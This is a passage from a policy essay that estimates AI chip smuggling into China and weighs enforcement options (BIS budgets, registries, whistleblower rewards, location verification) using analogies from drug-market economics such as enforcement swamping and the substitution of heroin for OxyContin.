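Smuggling could therefore be China's largest source of computing power or a fairly minor one, depending on a number that nobody has measured. Giving equal weight to the resale figure of 700,000 narrows the totals to between about 450,000 and 1.1 million, but that figure also rests on guesses. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note, though the medians are almost the same.

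The 25 percent comes from research on tax evasion (about 25 percent detected) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). Epoch AI considers these crimes more like chip smuggling than drug smuggling is. It argues that detecting a smuggler is easier than stopping a shipment, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier transactions. This argument works well for large networks, which buy from lawful companies that keep invoices and serial numbers.

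In other ways chip smuggling looks more like drug smuggling. Shareholders who lose money to fraud have a reason to complain, but both the buyer and the seller of a smuggled server want to keep it quiet. Exporters have little reason to investigate because, as Grunewald and Fist point out, US law imposes criminal penalties only for willful violations. BIS can't freely investigate inside China. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion they usually miss, but nobody does the same for data centres in Southeast Asia.

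Fraud is probably the better model for big buyers, and drug dealing for small shell companies. An average detection rate can hide a large difference between the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group smuggles 300,000 chips, and investigators eventually learn of 50 percent of the big buyers' chips and 5 percent of the shell companies' chips. They would detect 165,000 chips, or 27.5 percent of the total, and about nine tenths of those would be the big buyers'. Someone looking only at known cases would conclude that the shell companies hardly matter, even though they smuggle half the chips.

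Using the adjusted cocaine seizure share of 37 percent instead would give a similar total, about 410,000 H100-equivalents. But the comparison would be misleading, because a seizure stops a delivery, while chip smuggling is often detected after the chips arrive. The 1,250 servers that one group ordered and never received held about 10,000 chips, or 2 percent of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered. A refused order also costs a smuggler far less than a seized load. Officials probably stop a much smaller share of chips than of cocaine, even if they eventually detect about a quarter of the trade.

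### Evidence that doesn't depend on the cases

Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smugglers have a reason to create such a gap, because they must hide the destination from Malaysian officials but can legally sell the servers in China if somebody pays the border taxes. Gaps can also arise because countries record re-exported goods differently, so some of the $3.2 billion may not be smuggling.

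At roughly $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000, the price in an alleged Singapore case, it would buy 128,000. Either amount is most of the 191,000 total implied by an 80 percent detection share, and it came through Malaysia alone. The alleged Supermicro servers reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok, so unless most of them also passed through Malaysia, an 80 percent detection share looks too high.

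C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government shipping records and identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. It counted only chips that the documents named. Smugglers usually mislabel the goods, so the search missed most diverted chips, and C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

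Reports since April mostly point to a higher total. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relays a claim by two people who know Alice Huang, the businesswoman linked to Megaspeed, that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the 157,000 on Epoch AI's entire list, though the two counts may overlap. *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) cautions that the account did not establish how many chips physically reached China. The network also sold access to computing power.

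Other news suggests that fewer chips were smuggled. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the 50,000 missing chips, though Grunewald notes that the company has not said how many it found in the additional warehouses. Without Megaspeed, the 153,000 H100-equivalents would fall to about 109,000, and the total at a 25 percent detection share would fall to about 435,000.

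*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest recent figure, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. A server of eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 150,000 servers, or 1.2 million H100s. If the chips were all B200s, at about 14 kilowatts a server, the same power would run 107,000 servers, equivalent to about 2.1 million H100s. The figure dates from December 2026 and presumably includes most of another year of smuggling, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's median.

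### Checking the 2023 forecast

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird forecast that smugglers could bring about 5,500 advanced AI chips into China in 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 150 to 200,000. They put the chance of more than 25,000 chips at 20 percent. The forecast assumed that people linked to China would attempt large-scale smuggling and that governments would add no new measures against it. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, which is about 51 times the forecast and above its upper bound.

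The ranges overlap, since Epoch AI's interval for 2025 starts at 110,000, but the central forecast was far too low. Even if the true number were a third of the 280,000 estimate, or about 93,000, it would be 17 times the forecast. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in that case, that is about 16,000 chips, three times the forecast for the whole year. This comparison does not depend on any assumption about detection.

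Grunewald and Aird seem to have been roughly right about the number of smugglers but to have greatly underestimated how many chips each would move. Their inputs imply about 64 small shell companies (21 distributors × 1.7 for growth × 60 percent willing to sell × 3 companies each), each buying 100 chips a year. The later CNAS model has about 75 dealers, each selling about 1,560 chips. Dealers in China differ from shell companies abroad, but that is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold gap in volume.

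The same happened with cloud companies acting as fronts. Grunewald and Aird modelled two, each buying 8,000 chips, which would deliver about 12,500 a year, close to their published estimate of 14,000 for this method. They reasoned that fronts would keep their orders small enough to avoid press attention. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips in about three years, or some 45,000 a year, and Nvidia kept supplying it. By 2025, Grunewald and Fist had raised the range for a front's orders to between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year.

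Some of the error came from judgement rather than the model. The final forecast of 5,500 was well below the 14,000 for cloud fronts, partly because Grunewald and Aird had a sense that smuggling is harder in practice than it seems. Grunewald and Fist had made a similar mistake in October 2023, when they gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips the following year. Their later estimate for that year was eleven times as high.

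Changes in US policy explain only part of why the forecast was too low. Grunewald and Aird guessed that ample lawful supplies of the A800 and H800 would have prevented nearly all smuggling of better chips. The ban on both, and later the limits on the H20, help explain why so many people tried to smuggle chips. But Grunewald and Aird had already assumed a serious attempt, so they underestimated how much such an attempt could achieve. Smuggling also greatly exceeded the forecast even though BIS soon required licences for exports to three of the countries they had listed as likely transit points.

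## Enforcement capacity and the size of the illegal market

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 280,000 AI chips into China in 2025, up from 169,000 in 2024. BIS's budget hardly changed over that period. If a trade grows and the number of investigators doesn't, each smuggler is less likely to get caught, and drug researchers theorize that this lower risk draws more people into the trade.

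### Enforcement swamping

Caulkins and Reuter calculate that if a drug market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, sellers' risk per kilogram falls by half. Mark Kleiman, Reuter's co-author on the risks and prices model, called this enforcement swamping. The lower risk attracts more sellers, so the same police effort is spread more thinly still.

Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) explains the idea with the example of a school classroom. In a quiet class, the teacher deals at once with a boy who throws a spitball, and the other children learn from seeing him caught. In a rowdy class, she is busy breaking up a fight, so the other children see him get away with it. The same children with the same teacher can settle into either state and stay there.

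Drug markets may also have two stable sizes. A small market tends to stay small because buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, few people approve of the drug, and even light policing is concentrated on a few dealers. A mass market tends to stay large because adding or removing one dealer doesn't affect anyone's supply. Between the two is a tipping point, beyond which the market grows toward the larger size without any further push. In almost all models, the tipping point is much closer to the small market, perhaps at a tenth or a fifth of the larger size.

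Caulkins and Reuter conclude that enforcement can prevent a mass market more easily than it can shrink one. A hard campaign against an established market may cut use for a while, but use rises again when the campaign ends.

They present this as a deduction, and say there is "little empirical evidence one way or another" on whether enforcement can keep prices high in a new market. A market that never grew attracts neither attention nor good data. Drugs such as PCP and ketamine may have stayed minor because police kept them that way, or because fewer people like them. The last country to shrink a mass market was perhaps China, which suppressed opium in the 1950s by means that no democracy would allow. *Preventing Crime Waves* (2010) models a government that fixes its enforcement resources in advance. This model also produces more than one stable level of crime, but in it extra resources can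 make crime worse.

### Has the chip trade passed a tipping point?

In late 2023, according to Epoch AI, CNAS judged that smugglers were still moving relatively few chips. The number may have been in the hundreds, though nobody has a count. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000. Even if smugglers moved 10,000 chips in 2023, that estimate implies the trade grew fourteenfold in a year.

If the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 are close to the level at which the trade would settle, a tipping point at a tenth to a fifth of that level would be 28,000 to 56,000 chips a year. Smugglers passed that range in 2024 at the latest. On this reading, a few dozen more investigators in 2023 might have kept the trade small, and the large prosecutions of 2026 came too late to do that. Nobody has fitted such a model to chips, so the numbers only illustrate the theory.

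The theory fits chips in some ways. By mid-2024 a Chinese buyer could choose among dozens of distributors, and a network like that survives the loss of any one of them. Caulkins and Reuter also mention evidence that smugglers run the greatest risk of arrest the first few times they try a route, so a trade with years of practice is harder to police.

People take up drugs because their friends use them, but companies don't want computing power for that reason. The grey market in Shenzhen also depends on the lawful supply chain for every new server, so it may be easier to shrink than a mass drug market. Each generation of chips starts with no smuggled units in China. If early enforcement works better, BIS would get the most from its investigators in the first months after a new chip goes on sale.

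### What BIS has to spend

BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million in 2024, according to *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS. Its staff handle every export with both civilian and military uses, including goods that might end up in Russia, Iran or North Korea, and semiconductors are one of hundreds of categories.

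Grunewald and Fist put the BIS budget at $191 million in 2025 and say the enforcement portion had been falling in real terms, even though the agency took on far more work in 2022. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of the agency's emergency money. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, puts this at 10.5 percent of the total, which is consistent with the $191 million figure. The White House then asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal year 2026, an increase of 64 percent.

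Published figures for enforcement alone differ by more than a factor of two. Grunewald and Fist use $55 million, from BIS's budget request for fiscal year 2025. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies writes that federal spending on policing export controls came to $122 million in 2025. These figures are 29 percent and 64 percent of BIS's $191 million. BIS's total barely changed between those years, so the date can't explain the gap. Most likely the $55 million covers only BIS's enforcement arm, while the $122 million also includes other BIS work or agents in other departments. Neither source gives a breakdown that would confirm this.

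The table divides each figure by Epoch AI's low, median and high estimates of smuggled chips for 2025. The results are upper limits on enforcement spending per smuggled chip because they assume investigators worked only on AI chips.

| Spending | 110,000 chips | 280,000 chips | 751,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 million | $500 | $196 | $73 |
| $122 million | $1,109 | $436 | $162 |
| $191 million (all of BIS) | $1,736 | $682 | $254 |

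At the median, the larger enforcement figure works out to at most $436 per chip, or 0.6 percent of the $68,750 that each chip in a B300 server costs in the United States. If a tenth of the money went to AI chips, the amount would be $44 per chip.

Drug enforcement is much heavier than chip enforcement relative to the size of the trade. In the late 2000s, American governments spent about $30 billion a year on drug enforcement, against a trade that added roughly $50 billion in value inside the country. That is 60 cents for each dollar of value added. The 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025 would be worth about $8.5 billion at the $17,700 each that the Supermicro case implies. The $122 million spent on enforcement is 1.4 cents for each dollar of that value. The finding that more enforcement adds little to drug prices therefore comes from a market that governments police about forty times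 as heavily by this measure, so it is weak evidence that more enforcement against chip smuggling would add little to chip prices. The comparison leaves out spending by Taiwan, Malaysia and the chip companies, but it would have to be enormous to match the drug ratio.

Enforcement capacity also depends on more than money. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into Nvidia chips "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. According to the report, interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others frustrated the investigators so much that they began passing cases to the FBI. These are accounts from insiders, and senators want to question Lutnick on 17 December. If they are accurate, the risk to each smuggler fell in 2025 both because the trade was growing and because the main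 agency had nearly stopped investigating it. A bigger budget would not have fixed the interference or its effect on staff.

### Who replaces an arrested smuggler

Caulkins and Reuter describe a revolving door in drug dealing, in which dealers released from prison replace those newly arrested and arrests only maintain the status quo. In a large market, each buyer also knows several sellers, so removing one seller leaves no buyer without a supplier.

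Brokers in Shenzhen and owners of shell companies are about as easy to replace as street dealers, and American police can't arrest the brokers. Managers at server makers who can approve large orders are harder to replace because the job takes years to reach, and anyone convicted of diverting servers is unlikely to get it back.

There is a little evidence for this. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several major operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips, and the group that made up Thai buyers never found another source. But a profit of more than $2 million on a server leaves plenty of money to recruit new insiders.

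### Two networks and most of the known chips

Targeted prosecution works best if a few networks carry most of the trade. They appear to, judging by Epoch AI's list of allegations from 2024 and 2025. The Supermicro scheme accounts for about 141,000 of the list's 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed for about 111,000. Together they make up 89 percent of the total, or 83 percent by number of chips (130,000 of 157,000).

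These are shares of the smuggling that reporters and prosecutors have alleged, and the two networks' share of the whole trade could be much smaller. The 252,000 H100-equivalents attributed to them are 38 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 663,000 smuggled by the end of 2025. After Epoch AI's corrections for chips that may never have reached China and for exaggerated claims, the two networks' total falls to roughly 129,000, or 19 percent of that estimate.

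Large cases are also the most likely to surface, because they leave more records, prosecutors prefer cases that justify years of work, and newspapers prefer to report larger sums. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that found at least eight smuggling networks by 2024, each with deals worth more than $100 million. At about $50,000 a chip, the price in one reported order of 2,400 H100s, $100 million buys 2,000 chips. One such deal per network would come to 16,000 chips, or 11 percent of CNAS's median estimate for that year. The networks probably made more than one deal each, but a market with eight large competitors is less concentrated than the later cases suggest.

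So two prosecutions might remove anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of the trade. Even a fifth is far more than drug police could expect to remove by arresting two dealers. Trade records may eventually narrow the range. If Megaspeed carried a large part of the flow through Malaysia, the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments should shrink sharply once the company stops receiving chips. If the gap stays about the same, other companies were carrying more of the trade or took it over quickly.

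### Concentrating the threat

Kleiman's remedy for swamping was to concentrate punishment rather than spread it evenly. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016), which Altria also paid for through a contractor, gives an example in which each shop gains $300 a week by selling untaxed cigarettes. Inspectors reach 10 percent of shops a week and the fine is $2,000, so the expected fine is $200 and every shop cheats. If inspectors announce that they will visit only shops with odd street numbers, those shops face a 20 percent chance of inspection and an expected fine of $400. They stop cheating, without any more inspections.

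A government that can punish only a few offenders can deter more companies by publishing a ranked list of whom it will punish first. Suppose ten companies could each make $1 million by diverting chips, and the government can punish only one of them, at a cost to that company of $5 million. If it picks at random among ten offenders, each expects to lose $500,000, which is less than the gain, so all ten divert. If it instead promises to punish the highest-ranked offender, the company at the top of the list would be certain to lose $5 million by diverting, so it obeys the law. The second company is then the highest-ranked one that might offend, so it obeys too, and so on down the list. In theory, this deters all ten companies without the government having to punish any of them.

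The result assumes that the government detects every violation at no cost. Prieger and colleagues say that the advantage shrinks as detection becomes more expensive relative to punishment, and for chips detection is the expensive part. The penalty must also exceed the profit. Diverting 100 B300 servers earned about $27.5 million over the purchase price, before other costs, at the 50 percent premium of July 2025, and would earn $245 million at $3 million a server. Few front companies have enough assets for a fine to outweigh that, so deterrence would have to come from the threat of prison, which works only on people the United States can reach.

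Concentrated enforcement should therefore work best on large buyers and the managers who approve their orders, because Nvidia and the server makers already know who they are. BIS could, for instance, promise to inspect every foreign site that received more than a few thousand chips in a year, and use other methods for small buyers. Programmes of this kind have a good record against gangs. Prieger and colleagues cite a review of eleven evaluations, ten of which found significant reductions in crime. These results may not apply to chip smuggling, because gang members who meet police officers face to face are very different from the owners of a shell company in Bangkok.

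Higher fines are the simpler policy, and Washington seems to be choosing them. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach to exporters have slowed. Higher fines do little to deter smugglers who expect never to be caught, but training can help exporters recognise front companies and refuse their orders.

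### Records and licences

The best answer to swamping would be a tool that works on every chip without needing more investigators as the number of chips grows, and a registry comes fairly close. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner, which they say it could do under its existing powers. An investigator who found a smuggled server could then ask its last registered owner for an explanation instead of reconstructing its history from invoices.

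A chip registry would make false records harder to keep up, because someone would have to account for the same chips every year. Smugglers could still lie. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege altered serial numbers and a warehouse of dummy machines, and a shell company could register 100 chips and then dissolve. The rules would also need to cover small sales from the start, or smugglers would exploit the gap, as methamphetamine makers exploited the exemption for ephedrine tablets.

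The licence requirement for five more countries, which took effect in November 2026, raises the seller's risk on each sale because shipping without a licence breaks the rule whatever the buyer does later. BIS no longer has to show that the seller knew the chips were bound for China. But each application takes staff time, and licensing officers and investigators share one budget. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also raises doubts about enforcement capacity, along with the cost to lawful buyers and the choice of countries. If BIS is swamped with applications, it could approve them with little scrutiny and grant licences to front companies.

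### Sellers and insiders

Due diligence means sellers investigate their customers before they ship. Sellers' capacity to do this, unlike BIS's budget, can grow with the trade because each sale brings in money to pay for the check. Burnham wants Congress to require more due diligence, partly because US law restricts exports but doesn't stop Chinese firms from buying chips inside the United States.

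Although no new law requires it, Nvidia now makes cloud companies tell it who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. It can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule, which makes it riskier to order chips for a data centre that doesn't exist.

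Nvidia earns money on every sale, including the ones it ought to refuse, so it has a reason not to look closely at its customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and acknowledged the smuggling only at a Senate hearing in December 2026. Checks have also failed. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as diverted. But a seller's incentives depend on the penalty for ignoring diversion. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to somebody else, so it loses very little by refusing a doubtful customer. That could change when supply catches up.

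Rewards for whistleblowers would give people inside the companies a reason to report smuggling. Grunewald and Fist recommend a scheme like the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties they help to collect. That scheme has paid about $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. Grunewald and Fist think several of the smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. A clerk whose report led to a $200 million penalty would receive $20 million to $60 million, probably far more than any smuggler would pay for silence.

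A reward for tips raises the risk most for big operations, because every extra accomplice is another person who might claim it. It does less against a shell company with three employees and no assets for the government to seize. Tips also help only if officials act on them, which is a problem if the Commerce Department really did drop cases. Grunewald and Fist's related proposal would let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, so a case could start even if officials preferred to ignore it.

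### Checking where chips are

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could accept various proofs of a chip's location, from a company's written statement to a signal from the chip. A written statement barely raises a smuggler's risk, since a company that diverts servers will also sign a false statement. A signal raises the risk much more because it covers every chip and doesn't require an inspector.

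The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill. He says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

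On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the software as free to customers. It estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server that sent the request.

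Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification of this kind is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too imprecise to identify a building, but easily good enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, since Johor is more than 1,500 miles from Shenzhen.

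Limited coverage is a more serious weakness. The software runs on just over 100,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as 2.5 H100s, they would total 250,000 H100-equivalents, around 1 percent of the world stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025 (660,000 ÷ 0.03). Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start, and it applies only to cloud companies, so a front company posing as another kind of business would escape it.

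Smugglers can also switch off the reporting software and claim that the chip broke or is in storage. A missing report is useful only if somebody follows it up. If a million chips were due to report every month and 1 percent failed to do so for innocent reasons, an agency with fewer than 600 employees would receive 10,000 false alerts a month, with the smuggled chips hidden among them. Nvidia would have to sort through most of the alerts itself, and it can press customers for an explanation by holding back their next order.

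## What buyers use instead

If tracking and prosecutions made smuggled B300 servers impossible to get, Chinese companies would look for computing power elsewhere, as drug users look for substitutes when a drug disappears. The effect of a supply cut therefore depends on how good the alternatives are and how soon buyers can get them.

Economists measure substitution with the cross-price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases of one good when the price of another rises by one percent. If a 10 percent rise in the price of cocaine led people to buy 3 percent more methamphetamine, the elasticity would be 0.3 and the drugs would be substitutes. If people bought less methamphetamine, the elasticity would be negative and the drugs would be complements, meaning goods people tend to use together.

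*The Demand for Illicit Drugs* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) estimated how the prices of alcohol, cocaine and heroin affected demand for each. It found that the drugs were generally complements, so making one more expensive may reduce use of the others. The best evidence that users substitute one drug for another comes from two opioids with similar effects.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases its active ingredient, oxycodone, over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill and snorted or injected the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that turns gummy when crushed. The pharmacy price didn't change, but misuse became much harder. No illegal producer could bring back the old pill, so the episode shows how users react when suppliers can't restore a product that has been withdrawn.

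The federal government and the states were changing many opioid policies at the time, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2010 is weak evidence of the new pill's effect. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been, since the new pill should have mattered most where misuse was highest. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in states with high and low misuse. From 2011, they rose much faster in the high-misuse states.

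Each percentage-point drop in the rate of OxyContin misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Nationally, that could explain as much as 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent, but total overdose deaths didn't fall. The result held without Florida, which was closing clinics that sold painkillers freely.

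Some medical researchers object that heroin use began to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that deaths rose slowly from 2007, but that doesn't explain the sudden change in 2010. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, dated the change by testing each month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point. The trend in oxycodone prescriptions most likely changed in August 2010, and the trend in heroin deaths in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked turned downward at that time.

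Evans and colleagues also divided the states by how much oxycodone residents had used and how many had died from heroin. In states above the median on both measures, the growth in heroin deaths sped up enough to double the death rate in about a year and a half. Growth in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids slowed in the other three groups but not in this one. The paper's claim that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented is stronger than its evidence, because the national test couldn't rule out one-for-one replacement but didn't establish it either. The comparison between states is more useful for chips, because it suggests that substitution was most complete where the substitute was already on sale.

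Powell and Pacula's longer follow-up, *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021), tracked the same states to 2017. From 2013, deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids rose fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. A state whose earlier misuse rate was one standard deviation (0.23 percentage points) higher had about 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 in 2017 (20.4 × 0.23). Powell and Pacula think former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, and that its suppliers then developed a cheaper product. If the same happens with chips, the customers whom export controls push towards Chinese suppliers will help those suppliers improve.

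### Does prohibition make drugs stronger?

The move from heroin to fentanyl is also the main modern example of the "iron law of prohibition", the idea that tougher enforcement makes drugs more potent. Richard Cowan introduced the phrase in a 1986 essay on crack. According to Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023), Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis revived the idea in a 2017 paper and applied it to opioids. They pointed out that alcohol Prohibition had moved Americans from beer and wine to spirits.

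Smuggling costs rise with a drug's bulk, which favors stronger drugs. Suppose a weak drug costs $1,000 a kilogram to make, and a drug twice as strong costs $3,000. Without smuggling costs, the strong drug is 50 percent more expensive per dose. If smuggling adds $10,000 a kilogram to either drug, a kilogram of the weak drug costs $11,000, while half a kilogram of the strong one, which supplies the same number of doses, costs $6,500, or 41 percent less.

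Fentanyl fits this account only partly. *New Drugs, Old Misery* (Caulkins and Humphreys, 2023) reports that chemists first made it in 1959 and that its economic advantage over heroin was known by the 1970s, but that illegal fentanyl became a major problem only around 2015. Heroin was illegal the whole time. Caulkins and Humphreys credit enforcement with stamping out several earlier outbreaks, which would make enforcement one reason the stronger drug arrived late.

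Fentanyl is also up to 100 times cheaper per dose than heroin at the higher levels of the trade, so dealers would have reason to prefer it even if smuggling cost nothing. Pardo, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids*, conclude that suppliers drove the shift to fentanyl, not demand from users. They list simpler recipes, anonymous online trade and poor regulation in China among the causes. Dealers also wanted to get round drug laws, so prohibition played some part. *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America* puts more weight on the shrinking supply of prescription opioids as the likely trigger for fentanyl's arrival.

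Two other facts count against an iron law. Much of the fentanyl that reaches the United States comes in pills that weigh about 120 milligrams and contain only 2 milligrams of the drug. Caulkins told Undark that if traffickers cared that much about bulk, they would press the pills north of the border. Cannabis also became far stronger after legalisation. Before 2000, seized cannabis averaged no more than 5 percent THC, its main active ingredient, while licensed shops now sell flower with over 20 percent.

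The Taliban's first opium ban provides a better test, because one shock hit several neighbouring countries at once. Caulkins, Tallaksen and colleagues (2024), in *The Baltic and Nordic responses to the first Taliban poppy ban*, looked at seven of them. These five show how much the results varied:

| Country | What users turned to | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Fentanyl | Fatal opioid overdoses rose from 24 in 2001 to 83 in 2002 |
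| Finland | Buprenorphine, a medicine with a lower overdose risk | No fatal heroin overdoses in 2004 or 2005, though other overdoses rose |
| Latvia | No other opioid | Patients with opioid diagnoses fell from 1,661 to 740 in a year |
| Lithuania | A homemade opioid, until heroin returned | Drug deaths later passed their old level |
| Norway | Heroin, which became purer again | Drug deaths fell by more than half in four years |

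Only Estonia followed the supposed iron law. These are small countries with unusual drug markets, and Caulkins and colleagues can't explain why fentanyl took hold in Estonia but not in Latvia. Reuter, a co-author, told Undark that the iron law is too simple but describes something real, which is a fair middle position.

The arithmetic behind the potency claim applies to chips. By total processing performance, an A100 supplies about 0.315 times an H100's computing power, and a B300 supplies about 2.5 times if its rating is the same as the B200's. At $10,000 for an A100 and $68,750 for a B300, an H100-equivalent of computing power costs about $31,700 from A100s and $27,500 from B300s, a 15 percent difference. Adding the $4,700 a chip that Grunewald and Aird estimated for smuggling through shell companies raises these costs to $46,700 and $29,400, a 59 percent difference. Smugglers who pay by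 the chip should therefore favour the newest ones. The alleged smuggling cases have moved from A100s to B300s, but lawful customers also moved to newer chips over those years, so this is weak evidence.

### Older chips and gaming cards

Resellers in Shenzhen who have no B300s left are steering customers to H200s, H100s and even A100s, according to Fang. An A100 runs the same Nvidia software as a B300, so it is an easy replacement for a company that only needs to run a finished model for its users (inference).

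Between late 2025 and June 2026, the discount for buying old hardware instead of new shrank from about 60 percent to 40 percent per unit of computing power. In late 2025 a server with older A100 chips cost 200,000 yuan and supplied 2.52 H100-equivalents (8 × 0.315), or about 79,000 yuan per H100-equivalent. A B300 server cost 4 million yuan and supplied 20, or 200,000 yuan each. By June 2026 the A100 server cost as much as 600,000 yuan and the B300 server more than 8 million, or about 238,000 and 400,000 yuan per H100-equivalent.

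Growing demand for computing power of every kind must explain a good part of the increase in the A100's price, not just buyers switching from the B300. Few new A100s can be reaching China, so we can treat their number as fixed. With constant elasticities, switching alone could triple the A100's price while the B300's doubled only if the cross-price elasticity were about 1.6 times the size of the A100's own price elasticity (ln 3 ÷ ln 2). A100 sales would then respond more to the B300's price than to the A100's own price, which is hard to believe.

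Old chips use a lot of electricity. An eight-chip A100 server draws up to about 6.5 kilowatts, or 2.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.7 for a B200 server. But the chips' location matters more for the export controls. Most of these A100s were already in China, so a sale moves computing power from seller to buyer without changing the country's total. A heroin dealer can order more heroin when former OxyContin users switch to it, but nobody can order more A100s in any quantity, and the extra money mostly goes to their previous owners.

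Buyers have also turned to graphics cards meant for games and office workstations. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies modify gaming cards for inference, and that the price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a restricted workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 by June. By December, some companies were also training on desktop cards, according to Radar Digital's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift to Chinese chips* (2026). Gaming cards can run small models reasonably well, but they are a poor substitute for training large ones because they lack the fast links that let thousands of data centre chips work on one model. A company that trains on them probably has few other options.

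### Approved chips

The H200 is the best technical substitute for a smuggled Blackwell chip. It has about the same processing performance as an H100 and much more memory, it runs Nvidia's software, and a lawful buyer gets Nvidia's support. About 2.5 H200s replace one B300. The US has allowed sales to China since January 2026, but Chinese customs blocked the chips for months, and Beijing has since let in only small, tightly controlled shipments.

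Drug policy has a rough equivalent in methadone and buprenorphine, which doctors prescribe to keep people away from more dangerous opioids. Norway expanded methadone treatment after the first Taliban ban, which may partly explain why its drug deaths fell. Approved H200s could similarly draw customers away from smugglers. But methadone serves drug policy's aim of reducing harm, whereas an H200 supplies the computing power that chip controls are meant to limit. A million lawful H200s would give Chinese companies about a million H100-equivalents, 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025. The controls would have failed even if smuggling stopped entirely.

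Supporters of selling American AI chips to China argue that Chinese companies already have good domestic chips, so American firms should compete for their business. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* describes this as an industry argument that the Trump administration accepted. Critics of the sales answer that Chinese companies wouldn't need to smuggle in American chips if they had good ones at home.

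### Huawei and other Chinese chips

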